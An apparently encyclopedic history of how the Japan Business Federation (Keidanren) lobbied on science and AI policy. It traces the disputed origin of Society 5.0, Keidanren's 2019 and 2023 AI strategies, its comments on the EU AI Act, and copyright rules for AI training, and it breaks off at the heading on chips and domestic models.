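# Keidanren and Japanese AI Policy, from Society 5.0 to the AI Promotion Act

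## Keidanren and the origin of Society 5.0, 2014–2018

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's largest business lobby. Its members are roughly 1,500 mainly large companies, about a hundred national industry associations and a number of regional business federations. Much of its work concerns tax, trade, energy and labour. Since the mid-2010s it has also steadily pressed the government on digital technology and artificial intelligence. In 2025 Japan passed its first general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act. Keidanren's part in this history starts with a five-year science plan and the slogan Society 5.0, which it now says it invented.

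### How Keidanren lobbies

Keidanren's main instrument is the policy proposal (*teigen*), a position paper that it drafts in committee, adopts and addresses to government. Managers from member companies do much of the work. Society 5.0 eventually got its own subcommittee under the Committee on Future Industry and Technology. By 2017, when Keidanren's magazine published the round table *The Future Society We Envision*, a Toyota manager was leading the subcommittee's working group on regions and a Hitachi manager was leading the one on cyberspace.

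The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan covered fiscal 2016 to 2020. A 1995 law requires the Japanese government to draw up such a plan every five years to set the direction of public research. In 2014 the government turned its old science council into the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body that the prime minister chairs, and moved the drafting there from the education and science ministry. Keidanren liked the change, and its March 2015 proposal, *Call for Development of "Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan"*, praised the new council for taking on more members from industry.

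Keidanren's proposals can reach such a council in several ways. Keidanren publishes them and can repeat their points when a ministry opens a draft for public comment. It can also get the text into the council's meeting papers. CSTI's meeting papers include Keidanren's October 2015 proposal and *Toward Realization of the New Economy and Society* (2016). The filed version of the 2016 proposal is eight days older than the outline Keidanren published in English.

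Hiroaki Nakanishi of Hitachi and Takeshi Uchiyamada, the chairman of Toyota, both sat on the CSTI panel that drafted the 5th plan. By Keidanren's count, the council's secretariat had more than 30 staff on loan from private firms in March 2015, up from fewer than ten in 2001. Government and business leaders also meet directly. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2016), the science minister, Aiko Shimajiri, told a CSTI panel that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had just used such a meeting to call for research goals for AI and a roadmap for its industrial use. All this is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because with so many company people inside the process, it is hard to separate what business asked for from what officials already intended.

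A Basic Plan steers ministries and their budgets but puts no duties on companies. To steer companies, a government can pass binding law or rely on soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments that shape conduct without legal penalties. In 2015, CSTI's panel wanted Japan to take a lead in writing international standards and codes of conduct for connected systems, which are soft law. Keidanren wanted binding law that left room for new business. It passed on a complaint that the drone rules enacted that September would discourage companies from developing drones or using them in construction.

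### Three proposals and an interim report

Keidanren made its first proposals for the 5th plan in November 2014. Most concerned how science policy was run: reform of universities and public research institutes, a CSTI that actually used its powers of command, public research spending at 1% of GDP, and indicators that measured outcomes as well as output. Keidanren also wanted the government to name priority fields, such as information technology and the life sciences, and to promote the whole approach as a "future-shaping model".

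In a much fuller proposal in March 2015, Keidanren described a new industrial revolution driven by the Internet of Things (IoT), the connection of everyday objects to the internet to exchange data. Sensors collect data on people, machines and places, software (increasingly AI) analyses the data, and robots or other machines act on the result in the physical world. Engineers call such loops cyber-physical systems. Keidanren thought Japan could learn from Germany's Industrie 4.0, a joint public and private programme to connect factories, and worried that Japan made excellent single products but was too attached to component technology. It listed six industries that it hoped would become core industries, including "AI and robots" as a single item, smart cities, biotechnology, marine resources and aerospace. Keidanren estimated that new industries could add 100 trillion yen of value.

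How much of this was news to the government? Not a great deal. In a footnote Keidanren itself recalled that the government's first annual innovation strategy, in 2013, had already made "smart" technology and the building of systems two of its three guiding viewpoints. CSTI's panel also had before it an earlier official report, *Science, Technology and Innovation Policy in Japan's Medium and Long Term*, whose drafters announced the arrival of a "super-cyber society". And at the end of March 2015 the electronics industry's association published JEITA's *Proposals from the IT and Electronics Field for a Human-Centred Smart Society* (2015), again with cyber-physical systems at the core. (Keidanren had borrowed its diagram of such a system from JEITA.)

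The phrase "super-smart society" can be traced to CSTI's *Interim Report toward the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), which CSTI's panel completed on 28 May and CSTI published on 18 June. The report tentatively described a future that might be called a super-smart society, able to meet people's varied needs closely and efficiently. The phrase may be a month older, since CSTI's panel (2015) already had a draft of the report at a meeting on 23 April, which both Nakanishi and Uchiyamada attended.

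The panel returned to the term in September. According to CSTI's minutes (2015) of the meeting on the 24th, the chemist Kazuyuki Tatsumi objected that "super-smart society" sounded frightening even to a scientist like him, and asked for something kinder, perhaps a "people-friendly smart society". Yuko Harayama, the CSTI member who chaired the panel, answered that the phrase was only a placeholder, chosen when nobody could yet describe such a society, and that she wanted a "human-centric society". The management consultant Kazuhiko Toyama was reminded of an older theory, favoured by the company Omron, in which industrial society gives way to information society and finally to a society of optimisation. This sequence is close to the numbered stages that soon followed. Nakanishi and Uchiyamada attended the meeting but did not speak during this item.

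At the same meeting, the secretariat defined the term as a society that gives people the goods and services they need, when they need them and in the amount they need, so that everyone can live well whatever their age, sex, region or language. Less than four weeks later, on 20 October, Keidanren's *Urgent Proposal for Formulating 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) repeated that wording almost unchanged in a footnote. Keidanren therefore borrowed this term from the state.

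In the rest of the October paper, Keidanren called the interim report broadly in line with its own proposals but listed changes it wanted before the plan was finalised. It wanted two research programmes made permanent: SIP, which funds projects across ministries, and ImPACT, which funds high-risk research. It also wanted a shared technical platform for the new systems, more help for women in engineering, and a plan that covered health and medical data and gave a specific figure for public spending.

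### Who named Society 5.0

The Cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* defines the term as a human-centred society that closely joins cyberspace and physical space to support economic growth and solve social problems at the same time. It comes fifth, after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies.

Keidanren's *What is Society 5.0*, on a website about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, says the concept was "initially proposed by Keidanren" and then incorporated in the Basic Plan. But in April 2016, three months after the Cabinet decision, Keidanren's *Toward realization of the new economy and society* (2016) listed Society 5.0 under Japan's national initiatives, as a concept "introduced in the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan", and did not claim that Keidanren had proposed it.

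Harayama's account does not mention Keidanren either. In *Japan's Science and Technology Policies for Addressing Global Social Challenges*, a 2017 interview published by Hitachi, she spoke as an executive member of CSTI about how the plan was drafted and said, "We created the concept of Society 5.0". She traced her thinking to the OECD, where she had been a deputy director and worked on its innovation strategy. The interviewer was a research manager at Hitachi, which was Nakanishi's company.

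A contributor to a magazine of the state's Japan Science and Technology Agency (2017) offered another possible origin for Society 5.0, crediting discussions between industry and the agency's think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy. He mentioned in particular "REALITY 2.0", a proposal by one of the think tank's fellows.

The dates cast doubt on Keidanren's claim. Its October 2015 proposal, its last statement on the plan before the Cabinet decision, uses "super-smart society" but not "Society 5.0". An official outline from the same autumn, the Cabinet Office's *Structure of the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan (Draft)*, has a heading on realising a "super-smart society" ahead of the world. The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016) has the same heading but adds "Society 5.0" in brackets after "Super Smart Society". The name seems to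 have entered the text in the last weeks of drafting. After the panel's fifteenth and final session, on 10 December, Harayama took the text to the full council. CSTI's minutes show her announcing that Japan would call the effort "Society 5.0" and promote it to the world, and apologising for the foreign phrase.

The name therefore appears to be CSTI's. If Keidanren had coined it earlier, it would be very odd for Keidanren to leave it out of its own final proposal. The dates cannot rule out that a company member of the panel, or someone on loan to the secretariat, suggested the name in conversation. They also don't establish where the ideas behind it came from. Keidanren was arguing for cyber-physical systems, IoT and AI as the basis of a new economy two months before the interim report. It has a fair claim to be one of several bodies that pushed the plan in that direction, but that is a much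 weaker claim than saying it "initially proposed" Society 5.0.

### One per cent of GDP

In its interim report, CSTI had promised only to consider a target for public research spending. Keidanren wanted 1% of GDP written into the plan, and calculated the cost using the government's own assumption that nominal GDP would reach 600 trillion yen by fiscal 2020. The annual figures for fiscal 2016 to 2020 were 5.19, 5.38, 5.58, 5.79 and 6.00 trillion yen, a total of 27.94 trillion, or about 28 trillion. Spending in 2014 had been 4.35 trillion yen, about 0.88% of GDP, and five more years at that level would have cost under 22 trillion.

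The adopted plan kept the figure of 1% of GDP but set a lower total of 26 trillion yen, as Keidanren reported in April 2016. The total was lower because the government assumed slower growth. At 1%, 26 trillion yen over five years implies an average GDP of 520 trillion yen, compared with roughly 559 trillion in Keidanren's calculation.

Keidanren got the 1% commitment it asked for, but other business groups had also asked for it in 2015. These were the Kansai Economic Federation (Kankeiren) and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which wrote from the viewpoint of smaller firms. The Chamber's *Seven Proposals on the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan for Regional Revitalisation* (2015) came out five days before Keidanren's urgent proposal and put the cost at about 26 trillion yen, the figure the government adopted. The 1% target came from earlier plans, and Keidanren was asking the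 government to keep it. Organised business as a whole probably helped to save the target, but there is no sign that Keidanren's own figure influenced the decision.

A target is also not a budget. CSTI's interim report lists what became of the earlier ones:

| Basic Plan | Target for public research spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (1996–2000) | 17 trillion yen | Met |
| 2nd (2001–2005) | 24 trillion yen | About 21.1 trillion |
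| 3rd (2006–2010) | 25 trillion yen | About 21.7 trillion |
| 4th (2011–2015) | 25 trillion yen | CSTI expected a shortfall |

Keidanren evidently had this record in mind in November 2016, when its *Call for Expanded Government R&D Investment to Realise Society 5.0* asked for about 250 billion yen of new budget money as a concrete step towards the 1%. It pointed out that between 2000 and 2014 public research budgets had grown about tenfold in China and by half in the United States, Germany and Britain, but by only a tenth in Japan. By now Keidanren was also using Society 5.0 to justify the spending, promising that realising it would create some 30 trillion yen of added value in fiscal 2020.

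### Keidanren takes up the concept

Keidanren adopted the name Society 5.0 in April 2016, in its proposal on a new economy and society. It complained that Japan had a concept but no national strategy, and organised its demands around "five walls" the country had to break through: ministries, law, technology, skills and social acceptance. For the ministries, it suggested a Society 5.0 council under CSTI, in which departments and industry would work together. On law, it wanted rules that encouraged the use of data, and reform of regulations that hindered self-driving cars, drones and robots. AI appears under technology as something to fund, and under social acceptance as a subject for ethical study, including how people should relate to intelligent machines and what counts as individual happiness. Keidanren followed with more detailed proposals on data and cybersecurity in 2016 and 2017.

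The two vocabularies soon merged. Hitachi's published interview with Harayama included an illustration of Keidanren's "five walls". This mixing may help explain why Keidanren later remembered the whole concept as its own.

The concept's meaning was less clear. Introducing the 2017 round table, Keidanren's own magazine acknowledged that the phrase was spreading but that Japanese society had no shared, concrete image of what it would bring. One can also suspect that Society 5.0 was simply industrial policy. Much of what Keidanren attached to the name was research budgets, tax relief for corporate research and looser regulation, most of which it had requested before the name existed. Harayama's Hitachi interview offers an answer to both points. She said that digitalisation was only a means, that people had to stay at the centre, and that CSTI had deliberately left the concept open so that citizens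 could help develop it. She compared it with the "national innovation system", a notion that economists and OECD officials had also filled in over years of discussion. This is a reasonable defence of a research idea but a weaker one of a plan that directs trillions of yen, and Keidanren itself had asked for clear indicators to check such a plan against.

In May 2018 Nakanishi, by then chairman of Hitachi, became chairman of Keidanren. He had sat on the panel that drafted the 5th plan, whose main idea, Society 5.0, Keidanren was promoting. That November Keidanren published its fullest statement of the idea, *Society 5.0* (2018), subtitled "Co-creating the future". It defined Society 5.0 as an "Imagination Society", in which digital transformation combines with the imagination and creativity of diverse people to solve social problems and create value. This definition gives people an active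 role, unlike the secretariat's 2015 wording, which was about delivering the right service to the right person.

The part of the document with the most chapters, "Blueprint of Society 5.0 for SDGs", ties the concept to the UN goals through nine fields, including energy, healthcare, farming, finance and public services. This also built on the state's presentation, since Harayama had cited the goals when she took the plan to the full council in 2015. The document covers AI in the chapter on digital transformation, as one of the technologies driving the change, rather than in a chapter of its own. Keidanren did not give AI a separate strategy until 2019.

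The blueprint tried to make the idea concrete, but it remained vague. While preparing the next Basic Plan, officials conceded in the Cabinet Office's *The Society 5.0 We Should Aim For* that ordinary citizens found the concept hard to picture and that few could say from experience how it differed from Society 4.0. The Cabinet Office also searched companies' annual securities reports and estimated that only about 50 firms showed any interest in the vision itself, as distinct from the technologies. People did have opinions when the Cabinet Office asked them about specific futures. They had more hope than fear about changes in work, energy and farming, and were evenly split on self-driving vehicles. They had more fear than hope about healthcare, where the scenario had AI diagnosing illness and robots operating remotely.

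## From data policy to a first AI strategy, 2016–2021

Keidanren's position on AI grew out of its work on data. In July 2016, three months after adopting the name Society 5.0, it asked for a law to promote the use of data. Takashi Yoshimura and Yoshihiko Nagasato (2018) explain why in *The Future Society Depicted in "Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0"*. Japan had several laws to protect data but none to encourage its use, and Keidanren thought this made people too cautious. It wanted a basic law that would make electronic procedures, rather than paper, the default in government offices and give ministries and local authorities common data formats. In December 2016 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a basic act on public and private data use. Members of the Diet, rather than the Cabinet, had introduced the bill.

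Yoshimura ran Keidanren's industrial technology bureau and Nagasato had led one of its subcommittees, so they were assessing their own work. They write that Keidanren's efforts helped bring about the act. That may be true, but five months is a short time to draft and pass a law, so some lawmakers had probably started work on it before Keidanren published its paper. They also concede that the government's IT headquarters had so far done too little with the act.

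The government's growth strategy of June 2017, the Future Investment Strategy 2017, had Society 5.0 in its title. Earlier government documents had mostly used "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which was in the title of the 2016 growth strategy. Yoshimura and Nagasato credit the change largely to Keidanren's insistence. This is easier to believe than the claim that Keidanren invented the name Society 5.0, though CSTI had its own reasons to promote it.

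In February 2017 Keidanren proposed five public-private projects, on cities, regions, goods and services, infrastructure, and cyberspace, and asked the government to include them in the growth strategy. The government chose five fields of its own: healthy life expectancy, mobility, supply chains, infrastructure and towns, and financial technology. Yoshimura and Nagasato say only that most of these were compatible with Keidanren's proposals. The two lists clearly overlap on infrastructure and towns, but health and finance were not among Keidanren's five projects.

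Two more proposals followed in December 2017, too late to affect the June strategy. One was on collecting, sharing and using data for new business, and the other was on stronger cybersecurity. Keidanren also argued that data should in principle flow freely across borders, and was wary of China and Russia, which wanted to restrict the flow on security grounds. Keidanren's *Policy Proposals Industrial Technology*, a list of its papers in English, includes one on the coming enforcement of Japan's amended personal information law and a later one on the "ideal protection and utilization" of personal data.

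AI was still a side issue. In their April 2018 article, Yoshimura and Nagasato admitted that they had not discussed it in depth. They included a few paragraphs on the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and other experts had drawn up in California the year before.

### The task force and its committees

As of May 2018, Keidanren had recently set up a task force on principles for using AI, headed by Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. The task force was under the Committee on Future Industry and Technology, whose chairman, Kenichiro Yamanishi of Mitsubishi Electric, also sat on the government's AI Technology Strategy Council, according to the council's June 2018 minutes.

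Keidanren had a separate Committee on Information and Telecommunications. Its chairman in April 2019 was Hiromichi Shinohara, the chairman of the telephone company NTT, who was also a member of CSTI, as CSTI's minutes show. Keidanren's committee list of 1 April 2021 has no committee of that name, but it includes a Committee on Digital Economy, chaired by Shinohara and Ryuichi Isaka of the retailer Seven & i. This committee appears to be the old one's successor, formed between those dates. By August 2021 the new committee also had the AI task force, whose name now included "strategy" instead of "principles".

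The digital committee also had an international strategy working group. In these years Keidanren issued joint statements with American business on the internet economy and commented on the EU's data strategy, Data Governance Act and 2020 White Paper on AI. Keidanren's list of papers does not show which group drafted each one.

### How Japan was supposed to win

On 8 May 2018 the government held the first meeting of a panel that was to write national principles for AI. Kitano, the panel's vice-chairman, brought slides from Keidanren's technology bureau, *On Formulating AI Utilization Principles to Realise Society 5.0* (2018), which described Japanese companies as "a lap behind" in AI research and development. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2018), he compared Japan to a football team losing 5–0 away from home, and said that no ethical principles would matter if Japan ended up running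 on American or Chinese platforms.

Kitano thought Japan could still win in the physical world. A deep learning system has to keep learning as its surroundings and tasks change, so somebody must keep adjusting it to the factory, vehicle or hospital where it works. Kitano likened this to *suriawase*, the patient fitting together of parts for which Japanese manufacturers are known. He thought the companies that mastered it first would be hard to dislodge, but that if Japanese companies were too slow, foreign platform companies would hire them only to make cheap hardware.

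Others at the meeting were less sure that there was still time. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo said Japan might already have lost, and gave two examples from the physical world, a self-driving car service about to start in Texas and software that could diagnose an eye disease without a doctor. Yusuke Doi of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks disagreed, arguing that Japan was not behind at all if one thought of AI as something to add to existing technology. The underlying question was whether deep knowledge of a machine or a workplace is harder to acquire than knowledge of AI. Matsuo's examples suggest that by 2018 companies abroad were already acquiring both.

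### The 2019 strategy

Keidanren published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2019. *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) has the subtitle "For an AI-Ready Society". AI-Ready is Keidanren's term for companies, people and institutions that are prepared to use AI. The strategy has five principles:

1. Use AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
2. Use AI for diversity and inclusion.
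3. Make society, industries and companies AI-Ready.
4. Develop Trusted Quality AI.
5. Promote a proper understanding of AI.

Few people would oppose most of these aims. The fourth, Trusted Quality AI, has more content. Keidanren uses the term for reliable, high-quality AI, which it presents as a Japanese strength. For quality, Keidanren wanted open public data in standard formats, ways to reuse trained models, and an engineering discipline for AI. For trust, it wanted companies to state what they use AI for, to make their systems fair, accountable and transparent, and to consider privacy and human rights from the design stage. It preferred to handle liability through contracts between the parties, with better insurance for accidents.

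Keidanren's case for Japan's advantage was a tidier version of Kitano's. It held that competition was moving to the real world and named three Japanese strengths: *suriawase*, now applied between the workplace and cyberspace; *genbaryoku*, the shop-floor skill needed to keep data clean and usable; and the ability to run an integrated system.

To put this into practice, Keidanren offered three frameworks for companies entering fields such as healthcare, energy, mobility, manufacturing and finance. Under the social framework, a company trains its staff in ethics, writes internal rules and a data policy, and works with government and users on the law. The business framework covers field-specific platforms and cooperation across industries, and the technical framework covers Trusted Quality AI and technology that serves diverse users. The frameworks are meant to constrain and support one another.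 Business plans have to stay within the ethical rules, and engineers have to look for technical safeguards. Keidanren urged companies to treat the social framework as a competitive strength rather than a cost.

### Rating a company

The most practical part of the strategy is Keidanren's five-level scale, on which a company rates its managers, specialists, employees and systems separately. In shortened form:

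| Level | Managers | Specialists | Employees | Systems and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not started | Do not understand AI | Outsource systems; IT staff only liaise with suppliers | Rely on experience and intuition | Bloated old systems; data takes years to gather |
| 2. Early stage | See AI's potential but have no concrete strategy | A few understand AI and apply existing tools with outside help | Some know the basics | Some data ready for analysis |
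| 3. In progress | Put AI in the business strategy and commit money | Enough staff to develop the company's own AI | Use AI throughout their work | Workflows and business models turned into data |
| 4. Moving to AI-Powered | Include people who understand AI and data | Start on cutting-edge projects | Most have high AI literacy | Most business data open to analysis in near real time |
| 5. AI-Powered | Lead change across the industry | All engineers combine AI with their own field | All have a grounding in science, AI and data | Everything turned into data, including physical space |

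A hypothetical maker of pump parts has 600 employees. Its president gives speeches about AI but has no plan or budget for it, so the managers are at level 2. The specialists are at level 1 because the IT department passes requests to an outside contractor. The employees are also at level 1 because only veteran inspectors can judge the castings, which they do by eye. The systems reach level 2 because the company has put cameras on one production line and can analyse the pictures.

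This company has the shop-floor skill that Keidanren counted as Japan's advantage, yet that skill ranks at the lowest level of the scale. The two views are compatible because the inspectors' judgment is valuable, but AI cannot learn from it until someone records which castings they reject and why. For the company to reach level 3, its president would have to put AI in the business strategy and pay for it. The company would also have to hire or train people who could build an inspection system, digitise its workflow and give the inspectors tools and procedures for using it. Buying more cameras would help little, since nobody in the company could use the pictures.

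The scale measures a company's capacity to use AI, so a company could move up it without earning more or making better products. Employees use AI throughout their work at level 3, but the scale mentions setting and following rules on data and ethics only at level 4. The top two levels already use the word "AI-Powered", which Keidanren later put in the subtitle of *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023).

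There is some evidence that the scale and the advice around it spread beyond Keidanren. In a report on digital transformation, Chukeiren (2020), the business federation for central Japan, referred companies to Keidanren's AI-Ready guidelines for the preparations they needed to make. It is unclear how many companies used the scale to rate themselves.

### The government's Social Principles

Keidanren's strategy also reached the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the Cabinet. The Secretariat's copy is labeled "Document 1-3", so it was evidently a meeting paper, but it does not name the meeting or give any date other than the strategy's own. It is therefore unclear from this copy whether officials had the strategy when they settled their own principles.

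The government adopted its social principles for AI on 29 March 2019, 38 days after Keidanren published its strategy. The minutes show that a council of ministers under the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, covered the principles, an expert proposal for a national AI strategy and a plan for smart cities in a 27-minute meeting. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) sets out three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its seven principles cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency.

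One chapter is titled "AI-Ready society". Keidanren's influence is easier to trace here than with Society 5.0. Keidanren's slides had used the phrase at the panel's first meeting, more than ten months earlier. At the same meeting, Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan suggested making the whole world an "AI-Ready planet" and said that Keidanren's task force was already thinking along these lines. The panel's secretariat also named Keidanren's principles as one of three domestic sources for the panel to draw on, along with a communications ministry draft and the ethical guidelines of Japan's AI society. Both final texts call for an engineering discipline for AI and describe AI as a public good.

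This is good evidence that the term came into the government's text from Keidanren's task force. But some of the same people were involved on both sides. Kitano was vice-chairman of the panel, and Ataka had also worked on the government's AI road map. The idea of AI as a public good also came from outside Keidanren. Kitano traced it to international discussion, particularly the Partnership on AI, which American technology companies had founded and Sony had joined.

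The government's *Social Principles* also go further in places than Keidanren's five principles, which have nothing comparable on rights or market power. The *Social Principles* begin with the rule that AI must not infringe the basic rights guaranteed by the constitution and international norms. They oppose any country or company using a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly, and they call for care not to leave out people with weak technical skills.

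Keidanren and the *Social Principles* were close on the form of regulation. The *Social Principles* are soft law. They leave developers and businesses to draw up their own principles, and express hope for an international framework that is "non-regulatory and non-binding". They also call on the government to reform rules that hold AI back. The Cabinet Office's slides on the proposed national strategy share Keidanren's focus on industry, with the goal of making Japan a world leader in applying AI to real-world industries.

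### The EU's draft AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed binding law instead. Its draft AI Act banned some uses of AI and imposed heavy duties for "high-risk" ones, mainly on providers, the companies that supply the systems. It also applied to companies outside the EU if people in the EU used their systems' output. Keidanren's task force responded article by article on 6 August in *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

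Keidanren agreed with the draft's aim of trustworthy AI that helps solve social and environmental problems, which it said pointed in the same direction as Trusted Quality AI. But it found the definitions of banned and high-risk AI so loose that they might discourage companies from investing in Europe. For example, the draft treated AI in a "safety component" of a product as high-risk. Keidanren asked whether this included a home camera that monitors a baby or detects fires or burglars, and who was responsible for deciding. It also wanted clearer definitions of "remote" biometric identification and of the "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment of a system. It said the ban on subliminal techniques should cover only deliberate use, so that it would not apply to advertisements or games that had a subliminal effect by accident.

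Keidanren's main complaint about burdens was that the draft put too much responsibility on providers and too little on users. It argued that a provider that had checked the risks and warned its customers should not be liable if a customer then misused the system. It also considered it excessive to repeat the official assessment whenever a system changed, because developers improve AI continually. Keidanren opposed giving authorities access to source code as well, pointing out that the Japan-EU trade agreement prohibits demands for such access.

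Some of these requests are easy to defend, since a company can hardly comply with a duty it cannot interpret. The request on human oversight is weaker. Keidanren wanted to relax or drop the requirement for AI that had proved more accurate or less biased than human checks. But a good average record does not show how a system will behave in a new situation, and Keidanren's own 2019 strategy had listed unknown events among AI's basic limitations.

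Keidanren generally held that any new legal rules should be kept to the necessary minimum. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya had answered this kind of argument at the May 2018 meeting. If a technology has no rules and something goes wrong, he said, the public may demand very strict ones, which then take enormous effort to loosen. He gave the drone rules as an example and recommended passing a light law beforehand. Keidanren had passed on a complaint about the same drone rules in 2015, but it drew the opposite lesson.

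The EU met a few of Keidanren's requests, at least in part, in the Act it adopted in 2024. The draft had required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which Keidanren wanted the EU to clarify and make realistic. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". Authorities can still demand source code, but only if they need it to assess a system and other checks have proved insufficient. Keidanren did not get its way on subliminal techniques, because the ban covers systems with a harmful effect as well as those with a harmful aim. Many companies and governments lobbied over the draft, so even the changes Keidanren wanted may have had little to do with its paper.

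## Generative AI and the second AI strategy, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months anyone with a browser could use software that wrote text or drew pictures on request. Keidanren's 2019 strategy had been about preparing for AI, but its *AI Utilization Strategy II*, published on 17 October 2023 and subtitled "For an AI-Powered Japan", starts from the view that the time for preparing was over. "AI-Powered" is Keidanren's term for a society that uses AI in every field. On its Japanese slides, Keidanren called the question of whether to use AI a debate of the past.

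Keidanren kept its five principles of 2019 but had to revise its account of how Japan would win in AI. In 2019 it had expected competition to move into factories, vehicles and hospitals. The boom of 2023 was in text, images and audio, and Keidanren conceded that Japan was far behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It still counted Japan's manufacturing data, healthcare data and reputation for quality as strengths. It now added games, anime and manga to the list, which made copyright a central issue.

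### Rules and responsibility

Keidanren wanted AI to be "appropriately regulated" where its use affects human life, human rights or the nature of society, and free of excessive restrictions elsewhere. The English wording sounds firmer than that of Keidanren's Japanese slides, which use *kiritsu* (discipline or order) rather than *kisei*, the usual word for regulation.

Keidanren did not list the uses it had in mind or say who should sort them. Software that screens job applicants plausibly affects their rights, but a company could also call it an ordinary office tool. A law would have to settle such cases, although a lobby's position paper does not. In 2021 Keidanren had complained that the EU's definitions of high-risk AI were too loose, but "the nature of society" is even looser.

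Keidanren asked the government not to rely on legislation alone and to leave room for soft law, market pressure and voluntary efforts. It wanted responsibility to be shared among developers, who build the models; service providers, who turn other people's models into products; and users. If a hospital buys a diagnostic service from a Japanese company, the service runs on an American model, and it misses a tumour, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the Japanese company or the hospital. Keidanren wanted the government to clarify what each group is responsible for, but it did not propose a division itself. Its main worry was that officials would demand too much of developers and service providers.

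The government was already preparing guidelines for business, and Keidanren asked for them to be specific so that companies could predict what they would have to do. The economy and communications ministries published the guidelines in April 2024, addressing them to developers, providers and business users. These categories are close to Keidanren's own, but earlier government guidance had used similar ones, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Keidanren influenced the guidelines.

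Keidanren's one new request since 2019 was to stop dominant companies from abusing their bargaining position, both in developing AI and in running the platforms on which people use it. Keidanren feared relying on foreign models, so it was probably thinking mainly of American companies.

### A command centre at home and common rules abroad

Keidanren asked for a single command centre and a comprehensive strategy covering data, online trust and creators' rights as well as AI. It did not want another "superficial strategy" that merely collected the ministries' existing work. It had made the same complaint in 2016, when it named the ministries as one of its "five walls". Keidanren wanted the state to take a strong role in planning and funding AI but to regulate it with restraint. The AI Promotion Act later created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister.

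Keidanren wanted Japan's AI rules to be consistent with those of other countries. In its Japanese slides, it warned against "Galápagos" rules, using a common Japanese expression for things that evolve in isolation, like the country's early mobile phones. It hoped to see consistency come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's chairmanship in 2023, after their summit in Hiroshima. That September, the G7's digital ministers agreed to work towards guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

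The G7 leaders published both on 30 October, 13 days after Keidanren's paper. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, report what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, which makes it the kind of soft law that Keidanren favoured. Keidanren's paper, which it presented as anticipating the results, came too late to have had much effect on the text.

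Keidanren also wanted Japan to have a say in how foreign AI companies and platforms publish their specifications and run their services. At the same time, it wanted Japan to resist foreign governments' demands for Japanese companies' data, algorithms or models. These positions are compatible, because a company can publish specifications without handing over its source code. But Keidanren gave a weak legal basis for resisting these demands. It cited an OECD declaration on government access to personal data held by companies, and most of what it wanted to protect is not personal data.

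### Training on other people's work

Japan's Copyright Act is unusually permissive toward AI developers. Article 30-4, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" expressed in it. Data analysis is one of the law's examples. Extracting statistical patterns from a million novels does not count as enjoying them, so developers can generally train on them, even for profit. The article has an exception for uses that would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests. Keidanren's footnote on Article 30-4 mentions this exception but not the general permission.

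A company might train an image generator on a large collection of illustrations, and a customer might then use it to make a poster that looks like a well-known manga character. Article 30-4 covers the training unless the company was trying to reproduce particular works or the exception applies. It does not protect the poster, so a Japanese court would ask whether the poster is similar to the original and whether it derives from the original rather than resembling it by chance. The second requirement, called dependence, is hard to judge when the customer has never seen the manga but the model was trained on it.

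Keidanren wanted the government to explain both stages better, with more examples of how Article 30-4 applies to generative AI and a clearer account of similarity and dependence. It said any future law letting copyright owners opt out of training should not place "excessive limitations or burdens" on the businesses using their works. It also wanted to free users from the risk of infringement without leaving service providers to bear all of it, but did not say who would bear the rest.

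Keidanren proposed a system that would return "appropriate profits" to content owners according to how their works were actually used in training. It also proposed AI from which developers could delete specific data after training. It expected pictures and video to earn the most because they sell abroad without translation. It warned that without such a system, others would use Japanese content unchecked and Japan would lose income and competitiveness.

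Keidanren had reasons to court both sides. It set up a Committee on the Creative Economy in 2022, and Keidanren chairman Masakazu Tokura later compared Japan's content exports with those of the steel industry, according to Keidanren's *Chairman Tokura's Statements and Comments at His Press Conference* (2024). But payment according to use is difficult because a model does not normally record which pictures contributed to a new one, and in Japan many parties often share the rights to a single work. Keidanren acknowledged both problems but offered no formula for payment.

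Creators' and publishers' groups had already objected to the law itself. In July 2023 the music copyright society JASRAC argued that it was unfair to let companies train commercial AI on creators' work for free. In August, four associations representing newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers issued a joint statement calling for better protection. They complained that it was unclear when the exception for harm to copyright owners applied. Keidanren also wanted clarity, so that AI companies would know what they could safely do, while the publishers wanted owners to be able to refuse or charge. Keidanren's plan might have led to payment for owners, but it would not necessarily have required their permission.

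The government clarified the law without amending it. In March 2024 an expert subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs published a non-binding interpretation. Under it, Article 30-4 does not cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, and copying a database sold for data analysis can fall under the exception to that article. Copyright still did not protect an artist's style alone. This was roughly the sort of guidance Keidanren had requested, but the subcommittee had begun work in July 2023, three months before Keidanren's paper. Publishers had also been pressing for clarity.

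### Chips, data and domestic models

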